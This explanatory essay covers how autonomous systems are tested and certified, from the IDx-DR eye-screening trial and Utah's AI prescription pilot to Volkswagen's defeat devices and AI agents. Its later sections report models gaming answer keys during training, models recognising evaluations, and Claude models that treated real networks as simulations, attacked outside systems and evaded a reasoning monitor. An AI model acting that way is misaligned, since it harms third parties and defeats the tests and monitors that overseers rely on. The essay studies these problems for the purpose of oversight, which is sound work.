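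Armed forces have the strongest reason to rely on observing how a system behaves, since no specification can list everything an enemy might try, but they get few chances to do so. Suppose testers run 20 realistic trials of a new weapon and it never attacks the wrong target. They can then rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a failure rate above about 14 per cent, and only against the tactics their own side thought of.

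## How are medical systems that decide without a doctor tested?

Clinics see suitable patients every day, and experts can often establish whether a patient has the disease a program is meant to detect. Medical regulators can therefore ask for something close to a drug trial, with real patients and pass marks set beforehand. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did this for IDx-DR, which in 2018 became the first autonomous diagnostic system it had authorised. Utah is trying another method on a chatbot that renews prescriptions. Doctors check all its decisions at first and fewer later.

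### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A staff member at an ordinary clinic takes two photographs of each eye. Within seconds the software reports that it has found more than mild disease, that it hasn't, or that the images are too poor to use. No doctor checks the answer, but the clinic refers patients with a positive result to an eye specialist.

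*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports how the system performed at ten American primary care sites in 2017. The trial enrolled 900 people who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who photographed the patients' eyes had never done this kind of work before and got four hours of training.

The trial measured *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom the software clears. The protocol set two figures for each measure.

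| Measure | Level to rule out | Design target | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | below 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8 to 91.2%) |
| Specificity | below 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3 to 92.7%) |

To succeed, the trial had to rule out both of the lower levels. The planners used the design targets as the assumed performance when they calculated how many patients they needed. The paper describes sensitivity as exceeding 85 per cent. The estimate is above that figure, but its confidence interval extends down to 81.8 per cent. The trial therefore showed that IDx-DR's sensitivity is well above 75 per cent, but did not establish that it is above 85 per cent.

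The software flagged 173 of the 198 people with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it, a specificity of 89.5 per cent. The official figure is slightly higher because it corrects for a change in recruitment partway through, when the sites, to find enough cases, began looking for people with poorly controlled blood sugar.

An almost identical version of the software had caught 97 per cent of cases in a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues expected a lower figure in clinics, partly because the experts who set the right answers there had better photographs, which covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's did.

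### What fixing the thresholds prevents

A company that can choose the pass mark after seeing the score can make any system pass. Measuring ten things and reporting only the best result also makes passing easier. If a bad system has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests by luck, it has a 22 per cent chance of passing at least one. Requiring IDx-DR to pass on both sensitivity and specificity also prevented it from passing by calling everyone ill, which would give perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

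The software has its own threshold for how strong the signs of disease must be before it reports them. Lowering that threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms. If a company adjusted it after the trial, it could pick the value that happened to suit those patients, and the software would probably do worse on later patients. An outside firm therefore locked the software before the trial began and kept the images and results from IDx until it was over.

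### The patients left out

The main results cover 819 of the 892 people who completed the procedures. The other 73 include 40 who had no complete grading from the experts. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the software had been wrong about every one of them, sensitivity would have dropped to 80.7 per cent and specificity to 89.8 per cent, still enough to succeed.

The software rejected the images of the remaining 33, ten of whom had the disease. If a clinic sent these patients home, the software would in effect have found 173 of 208 cases, or 83 per cent. If the clinic referred all 33 to a specialist, it would catch all ten cases but also refer 23 people who didn't have the disease. Clouded lenses were far more common among the 73 than among the other patients, so a clinic with many elderly patients should expect more unusable images.

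### A clinic where the disease is rarer

About 24 per cent of the people analysed had the disease. For a share *π* of patients with the disease, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the probability that a flagged patient really has it is

*sπ* / (*sπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*))

The table applies the trial's results to 1,000 patients at a clinic like those in the trial and at one where only 5 per cent have the disease.

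| Per 1,000 patients | 24% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 209 | 44 |
| Cases missed | 31 | 6 |
| False alarms | 71 | 88 |
| Chance that a flagged patient has it | 75% | 33% |

At the second clinic, two out of three referrals are unnecessary, though the software is the same. The harm is moderate, because a specialist examines each patient before any treatment. A negative result is more reassuring there, since fewer than 1 per cent of the people cleared have the disease, compared with about 4 per cent at the first clinic.

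Sensitivity may change, however. The software found 37 of the 38 cases that threatened the patient's sight, but only 136 (85 per cent) of the other 160. A clinic whose patients mostly have early disease might get a slightly lower sensitivity than the trial did.

### When experts define the right answer

The trial compared the software's answers with those of an independent centre in Wisconsin that grades eye photographs for research, because no instrument can diagnose retinopathy definitively. Three experienced readers graded each set of photographs without knowing the software's answer, and the majority grade was used.

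The number of readers can substantially change the software's measured sensitivity. Suppose that each reader is right nine times in ten, that 24 per cent of patients have the disease, and that the software is perfect. Judged against one reader, the software would appear to have a sensitivity of only 74 per cent and would fail, because healthy people whom the reader had misgraded would count as missed cases. A majority of three independent readers would be right 97 per cent of the time, and the same software would then score 92 per cent.

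Some studies use *adjudication* instead of a vote. Readers who disagree discuss the case, or a senior reader decides. This can correct a mistake made by two of the three readers, but a confident reader can also talk the others out of a correct answer.

Neither method corrects an error that all the readers share. The trial's researchers also used scans to measure the thickness of each retina, and found swelling at the centre in 19 people. The readers had identified only six of them from the photographs, while IDx-DR flagged 16 as having disease. When the researchers added the scans to the definition of disease, the software's sensitivity was 85.9 per cent, close to the main result.

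The trial measured agreement with experts at one visit and didn't follow patients to see whether fewer went blind. IDx paid for the trial. The software also looks for only one disease, so it didn't flag six people with a possible sign of glaucoma. A patient who tests negative may think their eyes are healthy.

### Results in ordinary use

According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker of IDx-DR says more than 1,000 clinics have used it. That shows demand but is little evidence of accuracy, because a clinic normally sends only flagged patients to a specialist, so it learns about false alarms but seldom about missed cases.

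Larger studies of other systems help a little. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a test of a rival system, EyeArt, on 30,405 consecutive screenings in England's national programme. EyeArt caught 95.7 per cent of the cases that needed referral. This doesn't show that EyeArt is better than IDx-DR, because the two studies had different patients and defined a case differently.

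The same review cites a randomised trial in which an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye screening to 100 per cent. Screening more people may matter more than a few points of accuracy, because fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the eye examinations they should. Of 100 people with diabetic eye disease, 50 would be diagnosed if half saw a specialist who never missed it, and 87 would be if all of them used software as sensitive as IDx-DR.

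Changes to the equipment call for new evidence. IDx-DR's maker later paired an improved version of the system with a cheaper handheld camera that photographs less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the company's new study of this combination, which it ran at eight primary care sites in 2023.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah began letting a chatbot made by Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines. The law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but the state can temporarily waive rules to test AI products. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

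A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The program checks a record of dispensed prescriptions, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and then either approves a renewal of up to 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled drugs.

The terms are in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). They also include the company's main evidence beforehand, a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its software and the doctors chose matching treatment plans 99.2 per cent of the time. That was a different task from renewing prescriptions. Supervision of the renewals has three phases:

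| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5 to 10% of renewals each month |

Accounts of these terms differ. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that Doctronic required review of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, but the agreement requires review only for the first 250 patients overall. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10 per cent of cases.

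The agreement lists things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the program, but sets no score for moving to the next phase. Utah's later agreement with another company, Legion, sets required scores for a program that renews psychiatric medicines. Doctors must agree with the program in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

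### The first results

In the first five months, Doctronic's program recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. For the other 9 per cent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The program passed the remaining 28 per cent of all cases to a doctor, who thought this was too cautious about three times in ten. After about three months, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

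An agreement rate of 91 per cent would fail Legion's test. But the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the program as often as with each other. If so, a human doctor would fail the test too, so a regulator who sets such a threshold first needs to measure how often doctors agree with each other.

Doctronic also reports that either the first doctor or a second one approved 97 per cent of the recommended renewals. The second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, so this review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. A second review of the 91 per cent that the first doctor approved might have produced new objections.

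The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they checked a recommendation already made. In the IDx-DR trial, by contrast, the readers worked for an independent centre and never saw the software's answer. Utah has since started an independent review.

### What 250 clean cases can show

If doctors found no errors in the first 250 cases, the 3/*p* rule would rule out only error rates above about 1.2 per cent. At that rate, a service handling 100,000 renewals a year would make 1,200 mistakes. If doctors also checked every phase-two case and found no errors, the limit would fall to 0.24 per cent, or 240 mistakes a year. A 10 per cent sample would include about 24 of those mistakes. If doctors checked only a tenth of the phase-two cases and found no errors, those 100 checks alone would rule out only rates above 3 per cent.

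The average also hides differences between drugs. Suppose 1 per cent of patients take flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that was on Doctronic's list. A batch of 250 would include two or three of them on average, and none 8 per cent of the time. Reviewing 250 cases in each drug class would be much more informative, but the list has at least nine classes, so this would take at least 2,250 reviews. Even then, a class such as heart medicines would mix common blood-pressure pills with flecainide.

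### Objections to the pilot

In April, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after it went live. They argued that every renewal requires a new clinical decision, because doses may need changing and side effects or interactions may have appeared. The state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). This is a good defence of phase one, but it doesn't cover the later phases.

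Missing medical records are a more specific problem. The dispensing record shows which drugs a patient collected, but not whether their kidneys have started to fail. If the patient doesn't mention it, the program and a doctor reading the program's notes can make the same mistake, which the agreement rate would count as a success. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that such records matter most for long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It still recommends encouraging patients to share them rather than requiring it, because pharmacists and busy clinics often renew prescriptions without full records, and about 22 per cent of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider.

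The memorandum acts on other criticisms by proposing to take flecainide off the list and to require extra questions and doctor's visits for blood thinners. It also tells Doctronic to delete a clause that says the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised the concerns about particular drugs. They knew how each one could harm a patient, which an overall agreement rate doesn't show.

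About seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. In October Utah added three more pilots, including one for first acne prescriptions, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, had warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a system after it has been accepted, without the scrutiny it first faced (quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). The acne pilot did get its own approval, but a record of safe renewals is weak evidence that a system can safely choose a first treatment.

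### Should clinical AI have a licence?

Utah's slides list a doctor-style licence as one of four long-term models for regulating medical AI. Under that model, the FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division could discipline it afterwards, as it does doctors. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, favours a licensing framework. He argues that medicine standardised training to protect patients from unproven practitioners, and that software doing a clinician's work needs common standards for the same reason. He told Perrone (2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*) that Utah has in effect already given "something that is not human a medical license".

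The practical argument for a licence is that a separate trial for each drug would take too much work. Reviewing 250 cases for each of 190 drugs would take 47,500 reviews, and nobody asks this of a new doctor. Examiners test a sample of a doctor's knowledge, senior colleagues supervise the first years, and the licence then covers cases that neither the examiners nor the supervisors have seen.

The main objection is that generalizing from a sample relies on what examiners know about people. A doctor who handles blood-pressure pills sensibly has probably also learned why a heart-rhythm drug needs more care. Examiners have much less reason to assume this of a program.

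Opponents also point to accountability. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability". A program, unlike a careless doctor, has no livelihood to lose. A regulator can partly solve this by holding the company responsible, and IDx-DR's maker already accepts liability by contract. But a regulator might hesitate to suspend a program, because that would cut off all its patients at once, whereas suspending a doctor affects only one practice. These objections are strongest against a general licence. A licence for named drugs, each with its own evidence, would avoid much of the guesswork but require most of the testing that a licence was meant to save.

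## Can a system pass its tests and still fail in use?

Examiners who test drivers or doctors rely partly on what they know about people, and they can't assume the same things are true of a machine. A machine can pass its tests and still fail in use because its makers fitted it to those tests, because it behaves differently when tested, or because the software or its surroundings changed afterwards. General-purpose AI agents can have all of these problems, and nobody knows in advance what tasks people will give them.

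### What a driving test takes for granted

A driving examiner who sees a learner handle only five junctions can still reasonably expect them to cope with a sixth, because the learner has ordinary eyesight, many years' experience of how people and objects move, and a fear of getting hurt. So a learner who stops for a pedestrian in a raincoat will also stop for one in a carnival costume.

The engineer Philip Koopman is among those who argue that passing a driving test isn't enough to presume that a machine can drive safely. A 12-year-old who drives brilliantly still can't get a licence, because the law also requires a minimum age as a rough guarantee of maturity. A mature driver notices when something is wrong, improvises, and allows for other people's mistakes. The driving test doesn't measure these abilities because the age limit is supposed to cover them. Koopman wants developers to provide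 an equivalent for software, such as evidence of rigorous engineering, before a car takes a driving test.

Defenders of testing can reply that a program can take a much longer test than a learner driver can. If 1,000 copies each drive for an hour in simulation, testers get 1,000 hours of driving to judge, more than any learner could complete in an exam. Testers can also repeat one near miss with small changes until they find the point where the car fails. A result for one copy applies to every identical copy, whereas each new learner needs a separate test.

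This is a good reply about the amount of testing, but it only partly answers Koopman. A longer test gives more evidence about the situations testers include, but a person's common sense also helps in situations nobody thought of. Henry Liu, who wants a national driver's test for automated cars, told Fortune that a company ready for large-scale deployment should find a basic competency test easy, and acknowledged that no test could prevent every crash.

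### Fitting the system to known tests

If the makers know the test cases, they can improve the score more than the product. This can happen without dishonesty, because engineers fix the faults that tests reveal. If the tests always have another vehicle cut in 15 metres ahead, the car may end up braking better at that distance than at 12 metres.

Diesel cars in Europe may be an example. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, reports that some had passed their emissions tests but produced far more nitrogen oxides on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had diesels from several makers measured in real driving, and some besides Volkswagen's exceeded the limits. At the time, only Volkswagen had been accused of using software to cheat. The other makers' cars may have been better suited to the laboratory's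 fixed pattern of speeds than to ordinary driving.

An AI system can also learn to satisfy the tests without any engineer intending it. In reinforcement learning, a model often gets its reward when its work passes an automatic check. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) examined training episodes in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. Anthropic classed the argument in 42 per cent of these episodes as "The tests won't check this". In another 15.5 per cent, the model guessed what the answer key contained. In one case it worked out that the answer was 7 but gave 6, because it expected 6 to be the answer in the key.

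Such episodes were rare. An automatic classifier flagged about 2 per cent of episodes late in training for any kind of biased reasoning, so fewer than 1 per cent involved something the tests wouldn't check. But a certifier using the same tests would have passed the work in those episodes.

The usual defence is to hide the test cases or draw them at random, as Peng proposed for cars and the Pentagon requires for AI. This works less well if developers can take the test repeatedly. Suppose a company submits 20 versions of a system, each of which would pass 95 per cent of cases in the long run. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 97 per cent on a hidden set of 400 cases, by luck alone. An authority can limit the number of attempts or write new cases each time, but good cases are expensive.

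Hidden cases also tend to come from the same people as the published ones. If none of them thought of including a stopped school bus, it will be missing from both sets.

### Software that recognises the test

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected when the car was being tested for emissions, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test. In normal driving, it made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

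The software could be simple because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested cars in a laboratory, using a published sequence of speeds. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that the agency's violation notice listed the inputs the software used to detect a test, including the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. A car on laboratory rollers can follow a whole driving pattern without anyone turning the wheel, which almost never happens on a road.

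Volkswagen gained something by cheating, because adjusting a diesel engine for better fuel economy produces more nitrogen oxides. But a diesel car could meet the emissions targets without cheating, as a BMW did in the same road tests that exposed Volkswagen.

More testing of the usual kind didn't find the problem. Yacobucci reports that manufacturers had to test cars again after selling them, and that EPA tested a few dozen more each year. Researchers from West Virginia University found the problem by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen at first blamed a software fault and said a recall would fix it. Regulators had been catching manufacturers with such "defeat devices" since the 1970s, and had caught Volkswagen in 1973.

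A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA changed its methods. In the letter *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, Bunker (2015) told manufacturers that the agency might test any vehicle in conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to meet in normal use, but didn't specify those conditions. Daly and Krisher (2015), in *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating*, report that the changes included road tests.

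Unpredictable tests make this kind of cheating much harder, but they have limits:

- **Few products get one.** According to TransportPolicy's *US: Compliance and Enforcement*, EPA picked about 10 per cent of vehicle groups at random for its own confirmatory tests, and another 5 per cent because it had some reason to look at them. A group with a 10 per cent chance each year would escape random selection for seven years 48 per cent of the time.
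- **Results vary more.** Wind, hills and traffic all affect emissions, so a regulator has to allow some margin. Forty times the limit is far outside any sensible margin, but a smaller cheat might fit within it.
- **Some tests are too dangerous to run unannounced.** An inspector could hail a robotaxi like any other passenger and observe its ordinary driving. They couldn't safely push a dummy child into its path on a busy street.

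A driverless car could recognise a test track from its map position alone and drive differently there. An authority could check for this by comparing test records with service records. If a car takes 1.5 seconds to start braking for a hazard in service but 0.7 seconds in similar staged cases, the tests don't represent its normal driving. The test doesn't have to be secret, but the authority needs complete service records, which the company holds.

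### Changes after approval

Software that has worked for years can fail when its surroundings change. The makers of Ariane 5, a European rocket, reused guidance software from Ariane 4. On the first flight, in June 1996, the new rocket gained horizontal speed faster than the old one. One number became too large for the space the program allowed for it, and the guidance computer shut down. The backup had just failed in the same way, because it ran the same program. The rocket broke up within a minute of launch. An official inquiry found that nobody had tested the software with the new rocket's flight path.

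A change to the software itself can make a system less safe, and testers may dismiss the evidence. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included exercises designed to teach the model to respect boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The second version's training left them out, partly because staff suspected that the exercises made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse in safety tests, but the difference was no larger than the company had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found the second version much more useful, so Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

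Small differences between versions are hard to detect. Suppose the old version of a system does something harmful in 2 per cent of test runs and the new one in 3 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, testers need about 3,800 runs of each version. An authority deciding whether to approve the new version only needs to know whether that version is worse. It doesn't need to account for variation between training runs, as an engineer would to find out what caused the difference.

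Regulators can require a new approval for each change. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA and California's regulator assessed the company's repairs separately for each group of models. They approved repairs in stages between January 2017 and July 2018, and rejected the one proposed for 2012–2014 Passats with manual gearboxes. A process that slow would be hard to apply to software that changes every month.

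Requiring full retesting only after large changes would cost less, but it is hard to define a large change in a machine-learning system. Retraining alters numbers throughout a network, and the size of the alteration is a poor guide to which behaviour will change. Repeating all the old tests shows whether old faults have come back, but it can miss new ones, and the old version's trouble-free record is only partial evidence about the new version.

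### AI agents and the missing operating domain

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that uses tools such as a web browser or a company's files to carry out tasks. The same agent might write software and book flights. A general-purpose agent has no equivalent of a driverless car's operating domain, which makers can describe and authorities can enforce.

An agent has no stable operational profile either, because people keep discovering new uses for it. One that mostly drafts e-mails this year may be moving money next year. Testing it on even a perfect sample of this year's tasks would then give the wrong answer about how it will perform next year.

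### Models that can tell tests from real use

Language models can often tell whether a conversation is a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models also differs between test prompts and real ones, enough for researchers to tell the prompts apart.

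A model that can recognize a test does not necessarily behave differently during one. Li and colleagues asked models directly whether they were being tested, which probably shows the most the models can do. The study did not measure whether models try to identify tests unprompted. The records of real use came from public sources, so they may not resemble any one company's traffic.

A score of 0.89 is roughly what a model would get if it correctly identified four out of five tests and four out of five real tasks. Suppose such a model takes a dangerous shortcut whenever it can and believes the task is real. It would take the shortcut in 20 per cent of tests and 80 per cent of real tasks, so the tests would understate the danger by a factor of four. Testers would still see the shortcut fairly often, but they would never see it if the model recognised every test.

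Li and colleagues therefore want developers to report, alongside each test's results, how easily models can recognise it as a test. Testers can also make tests more realistic, but they have to keep improving them as models get better at telling tests from real use.

### Models that took real systems for a simulation

Volkswagen's software detected when it was being tested and behaved better during the test. Anthropic's assessment describes models that mistook real computer systems for a test, or for part of one, and then behaved worse.

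The assessment covers four incidents, all in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside company. In each, a Claude model was given a fictional target to break into and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models ran for about 10 to 34 hours and gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of them in July, when Anthropic considered them closer to operational failures. By September the company had concluded that the models' own behaviour was also at fault.

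In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. The repository removed it within an hour, but fifteen outside systems, probably all security companies' scanners, had already installed it. The model kept describing the internet as a simulation, and it clearly recognised evidence of real systems in only about 1 per cent of its steps. When Anthropic showed the evidence from the incident piece by piece to fresh copies of Mythos 5, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems.

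Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. At one point, these signs raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the systems might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but hardly changed what it did. The model abandoned its original plan only when it was told outright that the system was live on the public internet.

The models didn't all make the same mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it identified its target as real, but it continued in most replays from that point.

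Anthropic's tests before release missed the problem because they never combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The company has since built such a test in simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

Those percentages don't measure the danger in ordinary use, because the test program tries to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often real tasks create the same conditions. The newer models also caused severe harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A simulated test can't fully settle how they would behave if they believed that real people would suffer. Airlines face less of this problem because pilots know they are in a simulator but also know they could lose their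 licence for a reckless landing there. An authority could set a similar rule for agents by failing any that cause serious harm in a test, whatever they believe about their surroundings.

Monitoring a system in use can catch some of what tests miss. But one of Anthropic's monitors, which reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's steps, because the model's talk of a simulation was convincing. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about half of them.

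This is a company's account of its own products, although METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has agreed to investigate independently. Such behaviour can also occur without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate British government test that deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, in which it also took unauthorised actions.

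### Ability at 50 per cent and safety at 99.99 per cent

METR's *time horizon*, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the best-known measure of what agents can do. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people took. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

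*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks in November 2026. That is impressive, but it doesn't show that the models are safe, because an agent with a 27-hour horizon is expected to fail half of all 27-hour tasks.

If an authority wants a failure rate below one in 10,000 tasks, the 3/*p* rule requires about 30,000 tasks without a failure. Running them is fairly easy, since 1,000 copies of an agent that takes an hour per task would finish in 30 hours. Checking the results is much harder, because an expert who needs half an hour for each would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work.

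The test tasks also have to be almost free of mistakes. If one task in 1,000 contains a mistake that makes an agent appear to fail, and the agent really fails only one in 10,000, false failures will be ten times as common as real ones. METR gives similar reasons for not reporting even a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

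Extending the curve can't give the answer. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of 27 hours and an 80 per cent horizon a fifth as long. The same curve would put its 99.99 per cent horizon at about two seconds. A curve fitted mostly to moderate success rates gives almost no information about rare failures, so this result doesn't mean that the agent is unreliable on every task over two seconds.

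Even at moderate success rates, time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work is also messier than test tasks. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as the 80 per cent horizon OpenAI measured on its own internal work.

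A bigger difference is that task success doesn't measure safety. An agent that deletes a customer's records while finishing one of METR's tasks may still count as successful, and an agent that stops to ask for help fails the task even though it has done no harm.

### Certificates for bounded tasks

One response is to certify an agent only for particular tasks. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook recommends this for autonomous military systems, and Utah's prescription pilots apply it to chatbots, which doctors supervise less at each stage. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, proposes "autonomy certificates" for agents generally. It sorts agents into levels of autonomy by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who only watches. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may work in a given environment.

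METR's results give some support to certifying an agent only for the tasks it does reliably. On tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a mediocre average can therefore be dependable at certain tasks. But METR runs each task only six times, which is far too few to show a failure rate as low as one in 10,000.

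The main objection is that naming a task doesn't limit how an agent goes about it. Mythos 5 kept working on its assigned exercise even while it was attacking outsiders. Telling an agent to stay within bounds is also unreliable. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted targets immediately before a harmful step, but only 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier.

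Engineers can instead enforce limits outside the model, as run-time assurance does in aircraft. Suppose an agent pays invoices, and the bank's software lets it pay only known suppliers, up to $500 each. A mistake would cost at most $500, so the company might accept an error rate of one in 1,000. It could establish that rate with 3,000 correct payments instead of 30,000. The certificate would cover the agent and those permissions together, and would lapse if either changed.

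Certifying an agent separately for each job gives up much of what makes a general-purpose agent attractive. A company that wanted to certify one agent for 200 jobs, each to one failure in 1,000, would need to check 600,000 tasks. It would also have to consider combinations of jobs, since an agent allowed to read confidential files and send e-mails can leak the files, even if it does each job well on its own.

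A dishonest supplier can also search for inputs that fool the agent, and testing it on 3,000 ordinary payments might not reveal those inputs. The bank's software would therefore need to limit each supplier's daily total as well as each payment.
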